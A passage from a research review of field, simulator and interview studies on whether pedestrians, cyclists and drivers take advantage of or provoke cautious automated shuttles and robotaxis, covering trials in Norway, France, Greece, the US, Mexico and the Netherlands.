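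The paper gives no exact total, but the encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders that it breaks down by type add up to about 1,600, so the 21 cases make up at most a little over 1%. Nearly all the examples are of provocation. A coder would probably not have found it remarkable if a commuter crossed a second earlier than he would in front of a car because he expected the shuttle to brake. The count is therefore reasonable for people who visibly played with the shuttles, but not for those who quietly took advantage of them.

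The operator also told the researchers about a cyclist who, for some time, rode close past the shuttle almost every day and forced it to stop. This happened outside the filmed periods, so it is not in the data. If the story is right, that one person could have equalled the study's entire count in about a month. The operator thought it was intentional, which may be true, but a commuter who always overtook too closely would also have made the shuttle stop.

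### Whether people changed with experience

De Ceunynck and colleagues found very few signs that people pushed ahead more as the months passed. Cyclists' overtaking varied between periods at one site, but in no consistent direction, and did not change significantly at two others. The 21 cases were too few to show a trend.

Bjørnskau and colleagues interviewed people beside the same route and got different results, at least for cyclists. Among Oslo cyclists who met the shuttle at least monthly, the share who said they never yielded to it rose from 3% in June to 30% in September. Their average answer, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), fell from 6.65 to 4.31. More cyclists also agreed in September than in June that they often crossed in front of the shuttle because they knew it would stop.

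The jump from 3% to 30% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the June figure is one person in a sample of 32 cyclists. The September sample had 94. More of the June cyclists also answered "don't know", so some of the September answers may come from people who had since made up their minds. The fall in the average is statistically significant even with the "don't know" answers left out, so there was probably a real change, but its size is uncertain. Among cyclists in Kongsberg, the share who said they never yielded even when the shuttle was supposed to yield to them rose from 17% (six of 36) to 27% (seven of 26).

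The film and the interviews can both be accurate. Few cyclists crossed the Oslo shuttle's path at ordinary junctions, and the cameras recorded how cyclists overtook it, which they did from the start. A cyclist who said in a September interview that he never yielded to the shuttle may have been describing how he had ridden around it since May. Or he may have become bolder on the shared square in small ways that the coders had no category for.

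Bjørnskau and colleagues offer several reasons why cyclists in Oslo grew bolder and pedestrians in Kongsberg did not. The Oslo shuttles ran from 8 am to 8 pm and so met commuters, while those in Kongsberg ran only from 10 am to 2 pm. In Kongsberg, a town of 22,000, a pedestrian who forces the shuttle to stop may know somebody on it, whereas a cyclist in Oslo rides past in seconds. Kongsberg also aspires to be a technology hub, and some interviewees there said it was not acceptable to be negative about such trials, so people may have described themselves as more considerate than they were. There was some evidence, though not consistent, that frequent cyclists in Oslo were more confident than occasional ones that the shuttle would stop, and less willing to wait for it.

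### La Rochelle and Trikala

The Oslo team filmed from lamp-post height, whereas an earlier European project, CityMobil2, put the cameras on the vehicle. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) analyses 22 hours of film from the project's shuttles in La Rochelle, on the French Atlantic coast, in March 2015 and in Trikala, in central Greece, in early 2016. The vehicles averaged between 7 and 14 km/h and had an operator aboard.

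In La Rochelle the shuttle mostly moved through a wide space shared with everyone else, past cafés and tourist sights. In Trikala it had its own marked lane, much of it made from 800 former parking spaces. It also had priority at every junction and did not have to obey the traffic lights.

The coders counted an interaction whenever somebody entered the shuttle's path within about 5 metres, or stopped or changed course because of it. They could sort 516 of these into five types:

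| What the other road user did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed close alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed course | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it go | 22 | 15 |
| "Tested" it | 3 | 2 |

The layout of the street explains much of this. People kept their distance where there was room, but on narrow stretches, such as a one-way bridge in La Rochelle, cyclists squeezed alongside the shuttle instead of waiting for it to pass. In Trikala, people tended to cross in front of it at junctions and zebra crossings. But they also stopped for it more often at zebra crossings than elsewhere, although they had priority there. Madigan and colleagues attribute this to doubt about whether the vehicle would follow the rules, which was reasonable because it ran through traffic lights.

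Caution also varied with age and sex, much as it does around ordinary cars. In La Rochelle, people who looked over 55 were more likely to stop for the shuttle and less likely to pass close beside it, while children were the most likely to pass close. Coders judged everyone's age by eye. Women changed course more often than men in La Rochelle and stopped for the shuttle more often than men in Trikala. None of these differences appeared in both towns, so they may reflect the streets as much as the people.

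The five cases of testing resemble those in Oslo. A teenage girl in a group stuck out her leg as the shuttle approached, and two middle-aged men, on separate occasions, jumped in front of it. In La Rochelle, two teenage boys ran back and forth ahead of it, and another man seemed to be communicating with the operator. Madigan and colleagues call such incidents rare but note that they occurred once in every 100 interactions, or once every 4.8 hours, a rate per encounter close to the Oslo figure. At that pace, a shuttle running twelve hours a day would meet two or three a day. The trials lasted only months, and many of the people filmed had met a shuttle once or twice at most, so curiosity accounts for at least some of this behaviour. Neither town's trial ran long enough to establish whether it would wear off.

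The 14 near misses are more worrying and had little to do with people testing the shuttles. They include a woman who stepped out in front of the shuttle as she got up from the kerb, a woman with a pram who had her back to it, and a car reversing out of a garage. Five of the nine near misses in Trikala involved people at pedestrian crossings. Only one, in which a man jumped out at dusk, looks like a provocation.

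"Near miss" is a slightly strong term for some of these encounters. The researchers divided the distance by the shuttle's speed to get the time left before a collision, which was usually under one second. But the shuttle was travelling at only about 3 metres a second, and a comfortable stop from that speed takes about 1.6 metres. The shortest of the 14 distances was 2.2 metres. At 40 km/h, the same encounters would have been crashes.

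### Braking hard for cyclists who were in no danger

A year after the Oslo study, Pokorny, Skender and colleagues (2021) collected 220 hours of film at the right turn where the shuttles had cut in front of cyclists. Their paper, *Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles and other traffic participants*, covers 318 shuttle manoeuvres and 83 encounters. The shuttles yielded correctly to cyclists more often than in 2019, but they did so by frequently stopping hard for cyclists in the lane beside them. None of these hard stops was necessary to prevent a crash.

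So the operators had replaced one fault with another, because a shuttle that brakes abruptly can throw its passengers or be hit from behind. Sudden stops are a main cause of non-crash injuries among bus passengers. In several encounters the shuttle and the cyclist both stopped, each waiting for the other. De Ceunynck and colleagues suggest that the cyclists may have remembered that in 2019 the shuttle might well have turned across them. Players in the game Leader try to avoid this deadlock. In the Norwegian trials, the steward typically ended it by taking over and driving on.

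The Norwegian footage also shows shuttles braking for people who were only walking near their route, once for a bird, and sometimes for no visible reason. After a hard stop, the shuttles often had trouble starting again. In a residential area of Ski, south of Oslo, stewards routinely took control as soon as they saw a pedestrian ahead. This spared passengers the hard braking, but it also meant that pedestrians there often met a shuttle driven by a human without knowing it.

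Hannah Pelikan, who studies human-robot interaction at Linköping University in Sweden, filmed shuttles from two manufacturers on and around the university campus for *Why Autonomous Driving Is So Hard* (2021). Throughout the trial, the shuttles often braked suddenly and needlessly when cars and cyclists overtook them and pulled in ahead. She concluded that the shuttles didn't behave as cyclists expect others to when they coordinate in traffic. A cyclist who pulls in a few metres ahead of a bus assumes that the driver has seen her coming past and will ease off a little.

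Drawing on years of such film, Pelikan says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that people in a hurry have to make sense of a bus that has halted in front of them for no apparent reason, and some get annoyed. An engineer, by contrast, may regard stopping as the neutral choice. She would like the software to notice when somebody is making space for the vehicle and move into that space quickly. On that account, some of the impatience people show towards shuttles is a response to bad driving and would be just as strong if a person drove that way.

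Car drivers were less patient than pedestrians. At the Oslo right-turn site, 14% of drivers who had the chance to overtake a shuttle did so across a double yellow line, according to Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau. At T-junctions in Ski, half of the drivers did not give way to an automated van that had priority. Neither figure comes with a comparable rate for ordinary vehicles, but Bjørnskau and colleagues cite another Norwegian study, from 2022, in which drivers yielded less often to automated vehicles than to ordinary ones.

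Overtaking can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the shuttle. In Rochester, Minnesota, drivers reportedly followed a slow shuttle aggressively and passed it at crosswalks. To investigate, Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024) sent observers to the route for 27 days and ran a series of experiments, including one in a driving simulator, for *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*. They found more overtaking near the shuttle, including multiple-threat passing, an especially dangerous kind in which one vehicle stops for a pedestrian and blocks the view of a driver in the next lane, who carries on through the crosswalk. They attribute the overtaking to the shuttle's very low speed, the queues behind it and signals that drivers found hard to interpret, explanations that don't depend on anyone believing the shuttle will yield.

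The most favourable findings come from two 2019 trials in Quebec. *Study of automated shuttle interactions in city traffic* (Beauchamp, Saunier and Cloutier, 2022) compared the shuttles with ordinary motor vehicles on similar paths. The shuttles were slower and gentler, and more time separated them from the people whose paths they crossed. They were generally safer. However, they ran on quiet streets and always with an operator, as Beauchamp (2020) explains in an earlier thesis on the same trials. Measures of spacing also don't show who gave way to whom.

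### How much these trials test the prediction

De Ceunynck and colleagues think the prediction was not properly tested in Oslo, because people can learn to exploit a vehicle's caution only if it is cautious, and this shuttle did not yield to a quarter to a half of the pedestrians on its crossings. I find this convincing for the crossings and the right turn, but less so for the square by the town hall, where people moved aside even though the shuttle regularly slowed down or stopped for them.

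The low stakes may better explain how pedestrians behaved on the square. A shuttle 4.75 metres long, moving at 7 km/h, takes about two and a half seconds to pass a given point, so a pedestrian saves only about that much time by crossing in front of it instead of behind it. Stopping a bus full of people to save two seconds is rude, and more than three-quarters of the pedestrians whom Bjørnskau and colleagues interviewed in Oslo agreed that people should give way rather than force the shuttle to stop. The earlier arithmetic suggested that manners can decide who goes first once the danger has gone, and on the square both the danger and the time saved were close to zero.

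Those stuck behind a shuttle had something to gain by overtaking. A cyclist who normally rides at 18 km/h loses about half a minute for every 100 metres that she follows a shuttle at 7 km/h. She can avoid this delay by overtaking, which doesn't require the shuttle to yield, and most cyclists did overtake. People have little to gain by overtaking a robotaxi that keeps up with traffic, but a good deal to gain by pulling out in front of it at a busy junction. Because behaviour may depend on what people stand to gain, De Ceunynck and colleagues recommend that future studies look at places where many people are in a hurry.

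The steward also makes people's behaviour harder to interpret. Someone who steps in front of a shuttle with a steward aboard may be relying on the software, the steward or both, and may also behave better because a person is watching. In Lincoln, the three participants who forced emergency stops were testing the person with the switch. The man in La Rochelle who seemed to be communicating with the operator may have been doing something similar.

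People also had few chances to learn about the shuttles. The Norwegian shuttles broke down, stopped for roadworks and events, and were sometimes out of service for weeks. Bjørnskau and colleagues remark that people might have had to get used to them again after these gaps. The researchers had wanted to interview people at a third trial but gave up because so few there had encountered the shuttle. Trials also tend to take place on campuses and in science parks, where people are likely to favour new technology.

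*Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), a virtual-reality study of pedestrians and shuttles, notes that the few real-world datasets on shared spaces are still small and that research there has often overlooked shuttles. It also cites evidence that pedestrians perceive shuttles differently from ordinary vehicles, which is a reason not to apply the Oslo results to robotaxis, or robotaxi results to shuttles.

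In one trial, many people did test the shuttle deliberately. Ochs, Yazgan and colleagues (2024, *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure*) ran a shuttle at a public trade fair, between two bus stops fitted with sensors. Where its path crossed a walkway, they installed screens that worked like a pedestrian light and could signal people to wait while the shuttle passed. People crossed on red in 65 of 208 crossings (31%), most of them knowingly, to see what the shuttle would do.

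That is about thirty times the rate of testing in La Rochelle and Trikala, although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a share of crossings at a single traffic light and the other is a share of all encounters. Visitors to the fair had come to look at exhibits, and the shuttle was one of them. They were in no hurry, did not risk a fine, and probably assumed that an exhibitor's shuttle would not hit them. Commuters on the Oslo waterfront had no such assurance and were on their way somewhere else.

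## How pedestrians and cyclists react to cars that look driverless

The shuttles in Oslo, La Rochelle and Trikala all had somebody aboard who could step in. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues at Stanford University wanted to find out what people do when they can see nobody in charge, so they disguised a driver as a car seat, an idea they took from a prank video on YouTube. *Ghost Driver* (2016) describes the costume, a seat-shaped frame of wire mesh stiffened with papier-mâché and covered with an ordinary seat cover. Thin black fabric around the head let the driver see out. He wore black clothes and gloves and steered by the bottom of the wheel.

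Designers call this kind of experiment a Wizard of Oz study, after the L. Frank Baum character, an ordinary man who passes himself off as a magician. It lets researchers observe how passers-by who have not volunteered react to an apparently driverless car on a real street, with a person ready to brake. The Stanford group had no real alternative in 2015, because California did not yet allow a car on public streets without a human operator in the driver's seat. Researchers can also make the car drive badly on purpose, which no robotaxi company would let them do.

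The method depends on how well the hidden driver imitates software, though, and the Stanford group had little to go on beyond anecdotes that automated cars were slow. The driver can also see pedestrians' faces and may react, perhaps without realising it, to a glance or hesitation that software would miss. Because he had to drive in a costume, the group had him practise the route first without it, then with it in an empty area, and finally on the real course with no pedestrians about.

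### Sixty-seven people on the Stanford campus

The car was an electric Volkswagen Golf with a lidar, radars and cameras attached for show, and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". At the first site, it drove out of a car park across a busy pavement where pedestrians had the right of way. At the second, it drove a few times round a traffic circle full of cyclists between lectures, then left.

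At the car park, a coordinator radioed the driver with each pedestrian's direction, rough speed and distance, so that the car arrived just as the person was about to cross. On the first day the driver drove gently. On the second he approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly started moving again as the pedestrian was about to cross, to imitate a car with an unreliable detection system.

The cameras recorded 67 people, 49 at the car park and 18 at the circle, and 30 agreed to an interview. Of those, 24 said they had noticed that there was no driver, and 26 thought the car was driving itself. At least two people therefore thought so for some reason other than the empty seat, probably the stickers and the equipment on the roof.

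Nearly everyone walked in front of the car as usual. Only two people clearly avoided it by walking round it, both on the second day and both after looking for a driver. Others hesitated when the car moved again after stopping. One person waited to see what it would do, began to cross, then stopped because the car seemed about to set off.

The interviewees were forgiving. Of the 13 who commented on the car's driving style, 12 used words such as "safe" and "smooth". Only one person seemed upset that the car had crept forward, and said that a human driver who did the same would have provoked a much worse reaction. Rothenbücher and colleagues think people made allowances for a car that was still learning. The interviewees were people at a university in Silicon Valley, and those who disliked the car or were in a hurry may have walked on without giving an interview.

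The researchers concluded that most pedestrians behave normally in front of a driverless car, but they did not film the same car with its driver visible for comparison. Seven researchers watched the footage together and judged what was normal. Pedestrians also had little chance to take advantage of the car. They had priority and the car stopped for them, so most would have gone first in front of a human driver too. The study is therefore better evidence that an empty driver's seat doesn't deter people from crossing than that it doesn't make them bolder.

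The group also pointed out that pedestrians can't pressure software into stopping by staring at it, as they sometimes do with drivers. In an earlier field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues, drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. Losing this means of pressure matters little if the car reliably follows the rules. Rothenbücher and colleagues were surprised at how well people managed without any acknowledgement, and suggest that people have had practice with cars whose drivers they can't see, for example at night.

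### Bolder in Mexico City than in Colima

*¡Vamos!* (Currano, Park and colleagues, 2018) studied how 113 pedestrians in Mexico City and 81 in Colima, a smaller city near the coast, reacted to a car with a disguised driver. Pedestrians in Mexico City more often kept their pace and crossed in front of the car, while those in Colima more often stopped. The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* adds that people in Colima were more sceptical and tended to wait, whereas some in Mexico City walked directly in front of the car or nudged their friends towards it.

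People in Mexico City may cross more boldly in front of any car, so a comparison with an ordinary car is helpful. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, in a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands. Pedestrians changed their behaviour when the car seemed to have no driver. People in groups looked at that car for longer than people on their own did, but looked at an ordinary car for less time. Friends can point out an empty seat to each other, and the nudging in Mexico City also involved more than one person.

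### Ten cases of "griefing"

Two members of the group then helped collect incidents in which people made trouble for the cars. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reports ten such incidents over four years, from five studies in three countries, presumably the United States, Mexico and the Netherlands. The cars again carried a fake lidar, and their stickers read "Driverless Vehicle".

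Moore and colleagues call this behaviour "griefing", a word from online games for harassing other players by using the game's rules or physics in ways the designers never intended. The comparison is a good one, since any passer-by can take advantage of a car that brakes for everybody. They preferred the word to "bullying" because some of the people involved did not mean to be violent or demeaning. But "griefing" is nearly as broad. It covers everything from playful to aggressive acts, and they treat anything that delays the car as a potential problem for the company and its customers.

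The more playful reactions in Mexico City included walking in front of the car to see what would happen and pushing a friend towards it. Both are provocations that rely on the car braking, but pushing a friend puts someone else in danger.

It is less clear why people did such things. Moore and colleagues leave the motives to other researchers, who were still studying them, and say it is unclear how long the behaviour will take to subside. Their expectation that it will subside suggests novelty as a cause, which fits the excitement that Rothenbücher and colleagues saw on campus, where people photographed the car and posted about it. Fear is another possibility. One person told The Drive that they had tried to run away from the car because it was "creepy", and that not knowing how such vehicles work was part of the fear. Running away isn't griefing, but uneasy people may also want to find out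 whether the car will stop.

A rate can't be calculated from the ten cases without a count of the uneventful encounters. The studies at Stanford, in Mexico and in the Netherlands had 67, 194 and 130 participants, 391 in total. If all three were among the five studies, and each case involved one person, the share would be at most about one in 40. But some of the Dutch pedestrians seem to have met an ordinary car, which would raise the share, and any uncounted passers-by would lower it. The number of cases also depends on how groups are counted, since four friends pushing one another towards the car could be one case or four.

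The ten incidents are also ones the researchers thought worth showing, whereas the coders in Oslo went through their film with a fixed list of categories. Stickers announcing that the cars were driverless invited attention. Moore and colleagues filmed every interaction, so a full count would be possible. So far, the incidents show that some people in several places will provoke a car they believe to be empty, even in short trials, and that this behaviour predates robotaxis.

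### Whether cyclists notice the empty seat

All of these studies dealt mainly with pedestrians. The Stanford group filmed 18 cyclists at the traffic circle but couldn't safely stop them for interviews, so it is unknown whether they noticed anything. Cyclists move faster than pedestrians and must watch the road to keep their balance, which leaves them less time to look into a car.

Berge, de Winter and colleagues tested this on the campus of Delft University of Technology in *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024). They also tried to fix a weakness in earlier experiments, where people who reported seeing no driver may have seen an empty seat or may have failed to see anyone because of glare on the windscreen. In a study by Hensch and colleagues, 79% of participants correctly said that an apparently driverless car had no driver,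 but only 52% recognised a visible driver when there was one. Some of the 80% who noticed no driver at Stanford might therefore have said the same about an ordinary car.

The Delft researchers closed off a cycle path on weekends in November and December 2022 and had 37 people ride a 530-metre route, nearly all on their own bikes. On each lap, a grey Toyota Yaris approached from the left at about 10 km/h and stopped around 1.5 metres short of the path. The driver sat in plain view with hands at the top of the wheel on half of the laps, and was hidden in a seat costume on the other half. The riders did four laps without being told anything about the car, then answered questions. The researchers then told them that the car was sometimes driverless, and they did four more laps, calling out "Yes, driver" or "No driver" as soon as they could tell. Glasses with built-in cameras recorded where they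 looked.

By the end of the first four laps, each of the 37 cyclists had passed the disguised driver twice, at low speed and with no other traffic to watch. Eleven (30%) then mentioned that nobody had been driving. Another 19 talked about a driver without saying the driver had ever been absent, and seven did not mention a driver at all. With so few riders, the true share of cyclists who would notice in these conditions could be anywhere from about one in six to nearly one in two. Some may have noticed without mentioning it, although the interviewer asked whether anything had stood out.

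When asked to look for a driver, riders were good at telling whether the car had one. The 34 riders whose recordings worked got 127 of 136 answers right (93%). They missed a driver five times and reported one who wasn't there four times. So the riders could see into the car well enough, but most had not looked for a driver until asked.

In the recordings, riders looked at the car 27% of the time in the ten seconds before they passed it on the first four laps, and 45% on the last four. While the car was more than about 15 metres away, uninstructed riders tended to look at the ground in front of it, perhaps to judge where it was going. They looked at the car only when it was closer, and kept glancing back to the path. When it was between 10 and 5 metres away, they looked at it 26% of the time on the first laps and 65% on the last, when their gaze was concentrated around the driver's seat.

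Looking for a driver also slowed the riders slightly. Their top speed averaged 18.1 km/h in both halves, but their lowest speed near the car fell from 86% of that to 84%, a difference of about half a kilometre an hour. They slowed whether or not the car had a driver. In both halves they slowed most on the first lap, which suggests that people get used to such a car quickly, at least when it does the same thing every time.

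In the interviews, many riders said they felt safer when the car had a driver, though most felt safe even without one because the car was slow and they knew they were in an experiment. One realised the car was empty only while passing it, and turned round to look. Most wanted to be able to tell an automated car from an ordinary one. One said that knowing a car was automated would prevent the shock of seeing a distracted person in the driver's seat. A minority didn't care as long as the car was reliable.

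Most riders also wanted the car itself to communicate, preferably with lights, signs or a display, rather than a device on their bicycle. Some worried about having too much to take in. Berge and colleagues point out that riders look at a car in short glances, so any message on it must be readable in a single glance. "Most" and "some" are vague here because the researchers used ChatGPT to summarise the interviews and report its wording, but they counted by hand how many riders had noticed the missing driver.

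The riders came mostly from a technical university, and some of the international ones rode more cautiously than Dutch cyclists usually do. Engineers on a quiet path should be among the people most likely to spot a driverless car, so neither fact suggests that the 30% is too low. The car's lack of conspicuous equipment may matter more. Stanford's car had a lidar and stickers, and Berge and colleagues quote a 2019 study by Moore and others, who thought that few people would have noticed the missing driver without them.

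### Giving way to automated cars despite having priority

Two other Dutch experiments made sure that participants knew which cars were automated. For *Interactions between cyclists and automated vehicles*, Hagenzieker, van der Kint and colleagues (2019) showed 35 people at Delft ten photographs of a car whose path was about to cross theirs. Each photograph had three versions, one with the original car and two with the words "self-driving" added, either on a roof sign or on the side. Everyone saw all 30 images twice. They rated from 1 to 10 how sure they were that the car had noticed them and that it would stop, and said what they would do as a cyclist.

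Overall, the label made no reliable difference. People's average confidence that the car had noticed them was 7.0 for all three versions. Their confidence that it would stop was 6.0 for the ordinary car and 6.6 for both automated ones, a gap that could be due to chance. What they intended to do was almost the same for all three.

What participants had read beforehand affected their confidence that a car had noticed them. Roughly half had read a flattering description of automated cars as never tiring, speeding or drinking, and the others a more reserved one. The first group was more confident that an automated car had noticed them than that an ordinary car had (about 7.5 against 7.0), while the second group was less confident (about 6.5 against 7.1). By the second round of photographs, participants in both groups had become more confident that the automated cars would stop (6.8 and 6.7, against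 6.0 for the ordinary car), although they had seen only more pictures in the meantime and no car stopping.

The photographs in which the car had priority are the most relevant to whether people take advantage of automated cars. Asked whether the car would stop if they rode on, people gave the automated cars about 6 out of 10 and the ordinary car 5.3, but they were no more inclined to ride on in front of the automated ones. The sample was too small to settle much, and a still photograph doesn't show speed, which cyclists would normally use to judge.

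In *Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections*, Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker (2020) tested a far larger group, 1,009 regular cyclists from a Dutch online panel. Each participant watched 15 short animations shown from the cyclist's viewpoint, with the handlebars in view. In each one, the cyclist had the right of way at a junction without traffic lights, and a car approached without slowing. The animation stopped while there was still time to avoid a crash, and the participant chose whether to ride on or slow down.

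The car in the animations was either an ordinary one, an automated one modelled on Google's early prototype with a lidar on its roof, or the same automated car with a green "GO" on its roof. The researchers had told participants that "GO" meant the car had detected them and was about to yield. Before the animations, each participant watched a film of about a minute about automated vehicles, which either stressed their benefits for road safety, stressed their faults and a fatal crash, or was neutral.

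On average, participants would have slowed down for 41% of the automated cars, 31% of the ordinary cars and 24% of the automated cars with the sign. The results by introductory film, combined from the figures for the separate groups, are:

| Approaching car | After the negative film | After the neutral film | After the positive film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 48% | 38% | 38% |
| Ordinary | 33% | 30% | 31% |
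| Automated, with "GO" sign | 30% | 23% | 19% |

Bad news about automated cars made people give way to them more. Good news made no difference for the plain automated car compared with the neutral film, and even after it people gave up their priority to that car more often than to an ordinary one. This is the reverse of what Millard-Ball predicted. Only when the car announced that it would yield did people insist on their priority more than they would with a human driver, and that hardly counts as taking advantage, since the priority was theirs by law. (Whether such displays are a good idea is a separate matter.)

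People who distrusted automated vehicles slowed down more often for both kinds of automated car, with a moderate correlation of about 0.37. The correlation was 0.24 for the ordinary car, so part of the link may reflect general caution when cycling rather than distrust of the technology. Trust in technology in general was less closely related to slowing down. Participants answered the trust questions after the films and animations, which may have influenced their answers.

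Many participants chose to slow down even when they thought the car would yield. They did so in 21% of such cases with the plain automated car, compared with 16% with the ordinary car and 13% with the one with the sign. Vlakveld and colleagues count these as mistakes on the safe side, and some may be slips by people who had forgotten their previous answer. But slowing down is sensible for someone who is fairly sure the car will stop and would be badly hurt if it didn't. Millard-Ball's prediction depends on people being certain that the car will stop, and these cyclists were not.

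The later the animation stopped, the more often people slowed down, from 28% in the earliest version to 35% in the latest (the paper's abstract has this the wrong way round). The increase was about the same for all three cars. The experiment artificially encouraged caution, because the cars never slowed before the film ended, whereas a real automated car would usually have begun to brake. On the other hand, the participants were at a computer and did not risk injury by riding on. Hardly any of them can have encountered a driverless car, so their answers reflect what they had heard about such cars rather than experience with them.

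### Pushing ahead of a car one has not recognised

A cyclist can't deliberately exploit a car's software if she doesn't know that software is driving. If she goes first because she expects a driver to stop, she takes the same risk as with any other car. She can still benefit from the car's caution, as the Oslo cyclists who pulled in close ahead of the shuttle may have done when it braked behind them.

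The missing driver is also a poor clue for somebody who has to decide quickly. A cyclist at 18 km/h covers 5 metres a second and needs about 13 metres to stop, given the 2-second reaction time and the braking rate that Vlakveld and colleagues assume for cyclists. The uninstructed riders in Delft began looking at the car itself only when it was about 15 metres away. On those rough figures, she has less than half a second to look into the car, see that the seat is empty and decide to ride on because of it. She could get more time by slowing down, as the Delft riders did when they were looking for a driver, but she would lose some of the time she hoped to save.

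From a distance, a pedestrian would more likely recognise a driverless car by its roof sensors or company markings than by its empty driver's seat. The contrast between the Stanford and Delft results supports this, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. But in a second experiment, Li and colleagues showed 101 people online videos of a hidden-driver car and found that noticing the missing driver was the only significant predictor of believing that the car drove itself. People watching a video can look at the seat throughout, though. Residents of a city with thousands of robotaxis will also know what the cars look like, which participants in these experiments had little chance to learn.

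Some experiments may also find no change in behaviour because participants do not recognise the car as driverless. In her 2017 Delft thesis, Rodríguez Palmeiro tested whether pedestrians cross differently in front of an automated car. She and her colleagues reported in 2018 that pedestrians accepted the same gaps in front of an apparently driverless car as in front of an ordinary one, although they felt somewhat less secure. Vlakveld and colleagues suggest that crossing a road is so routine that people do it the same way whatever they feel. But only 40% of the participants believed that the car was automated, one of the lowest shares in any study of this kind, according to Berge and colleagues. The rest therefore had no reason to change their behaviour.

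Counts of real traffic would also dilute the effect, because they include people who don't recognise the cars. Suppose that 30% of cyclists recognise an automated car, as in Delft, and that those who do go first 20 percentage points more often than they would in front of a human driver. The average difference across all cyclists would be only 6 points, which a study of a few hundred encounters could easily miss. As more people learned to recognise the cars, the average difference would grow even if those who already recognised them became no bolder.

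## Robotaxis as residents of American cities meet them

Few participants in the hidden-driver experiments had met a driverless car before, and most of the cyclists in Delft did not notice an empty driver's seat. People who live where robotaxis operate have far more experience with driverless cars. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 of them online for *It's just another car driving*, asking how they behave around the cars and how they see others behave.

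A recruitment agency supplied 43 of the participants. Seven more came from a Reddit forum about self-driving cars, and two through acquaintances of those seven. The researchers paid participants between $25 and $80 and turned away anyone who never encountered the cars. Of the 34 people who said how often they met the cars on foot, 26 did so at least once a week. The participants are not representative of any city, since 37 of the 45 who described their education had a university degree, and the forum members probably knew more about the software than their neighbours.

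Most of these residents could tell which cars were automated, so they could treat a robotaxi differently from the cars around it. When asked how they could tell, 50 mentioned the sensors, 34 the missing driver and 23 the company's branding. Seven said people could confuse a robotaxi with another kind of car, such as a mapping vehicle.

### What the 52 people mentioned

The researchers sorted the interviews into themes and counted how many participants mentioned each one:

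| Reaction | What it covers | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| More caution | Hesitating or acting defensively near the car | 19 |
| Letting the car pass | Waiting until it has gone before moving | 17 |
| Waving or staring | Also stopping to photograph or film it | 16 |
| Keeping a greater distance | Slowing down to leave more room | 15 |
| Resisting | Criticism, avoidance, protest or attack | 14 |
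| Overtaking | Speeding up to get past it from behind | 10 |
| Taking advantage | Cutting in, slowing it down or stepping out in front of it | 10 |
| Paying more attention | Being more alert near the car | 8 |

These figures count how many participants mentioned a behaviour, not how often it happened. A participant who once saw a stranger cut in front of a robotaxi counts the same as one who does it every morning. One person can also appear in several rows, so adding up the cautious reactions would count some people two or three times. The questions focused on communication and safety, so someone who regularly cut in front of robotaxis might not have mentioned it.

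The figure of 14 for resisting is less alarming than it looks, because the theme includes criticising the cars on social media and changing direction to keep away from one, as well as protesting against them or attacking them. Someone who takes another street to avoid a robotaxi has more in common with the 19 cautious people than with a vandal. The researchers give a single figure for all of this, so it doesn't show how many people are hostile enough to do damage.

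"Taking advantage" also covers different motives. One participant said that a driver who needs to merge can save time by picking out the "robot car" and cutting in front of it, because it will stop. Another had found it "really fun to play with them" by waiting at the kerb until the last second and then stepping off, which made the car stop. A third used to ride deliberately slowly in the bike lane when there was a car behind from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. The car would not pass, and eventually stopped completely. The last two gained no time and were provoking the cars for amusement, so probably fewer than ten participants described pushing ahead out of self-interest.

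Some participants were confident that the car would stop if they pushed ahead. One had learned this as a passenger and said the cars stop "even when you don't want them to stop". Regular passengers see the car brake for other people on every trip, so they learn how it behaves much faster than they would by crossing the road in front of it. But twenty participants were unsure whether the cars had detected them, and one said they would probably wait for an automated vehicle to go rather than cross in front of it. Another said experience had shown time and again that the cars stop, but also described jogging across a side street when a turning car failed to slow down.

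Participants who expressed trust in the cars were more likely to mention taking advantage of them, and those who expressed distrust were more likely to mention caution, waiting and keeping their distance, as Millard-Ball's argument predicts. The statistical evidence is weak, though, because the researchers looked for correlations among about 80 themes. That makes roughly 3,000 possible pairs, about 150 of which would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The link with trust is more believable than most because there was a reason to expect it beforehand. People who felt a lack of control over the cars were also more likely to mention taking advantage of them, but this finding is less reliable.

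### What annoyed them

Just over half the participants (27) mentioned cars that stopped or got stuck, failed to find a way round an obstacle, or blocked traffic, sometimes including emergency crews. Seventeen described more frustration or anger, either their own or other people's. In one account, a robotaxi stopped in the middle of a junction to let another car turn left, but the other car couldn't turn and a queue built up.

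Of the 52, 32 described the cars as cautious or strictly law-abiding, which people considered good for safety but also irritating. One driver, who said they always drove five miles an hour over the speed limit, complained of being stuck behind cars that sometimes travelled below it. A cyclist had the opposite complaint, that a car kept creeping towards them when it should have stopped.

But ten people described *less* anger, because a driverless car doesn't react to horns or gestures. One said, "There's nothing there to be angry at." The cyclist who had been frustrated by the creeping car also said they no longer engaged in road rage, though they used to yell at human drivers and had given some of them the finger. The lack of a driver doesn't calm everybody, however. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a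 traffic light, called the police, and wanted to know whom she could yell at.

Some of the interview material is about Tesla's level 2 driver-assistance system or test cars with a safety operator aboard, rather than driverless cars. Eight participants mentioned a car that kept going and hit or nearly hit somebody, but a Tesla had hit one of them from behind on a freeway while its driver was asleep. That is a reason to distrust automation, but it reveals little about how people treat robotaxis.

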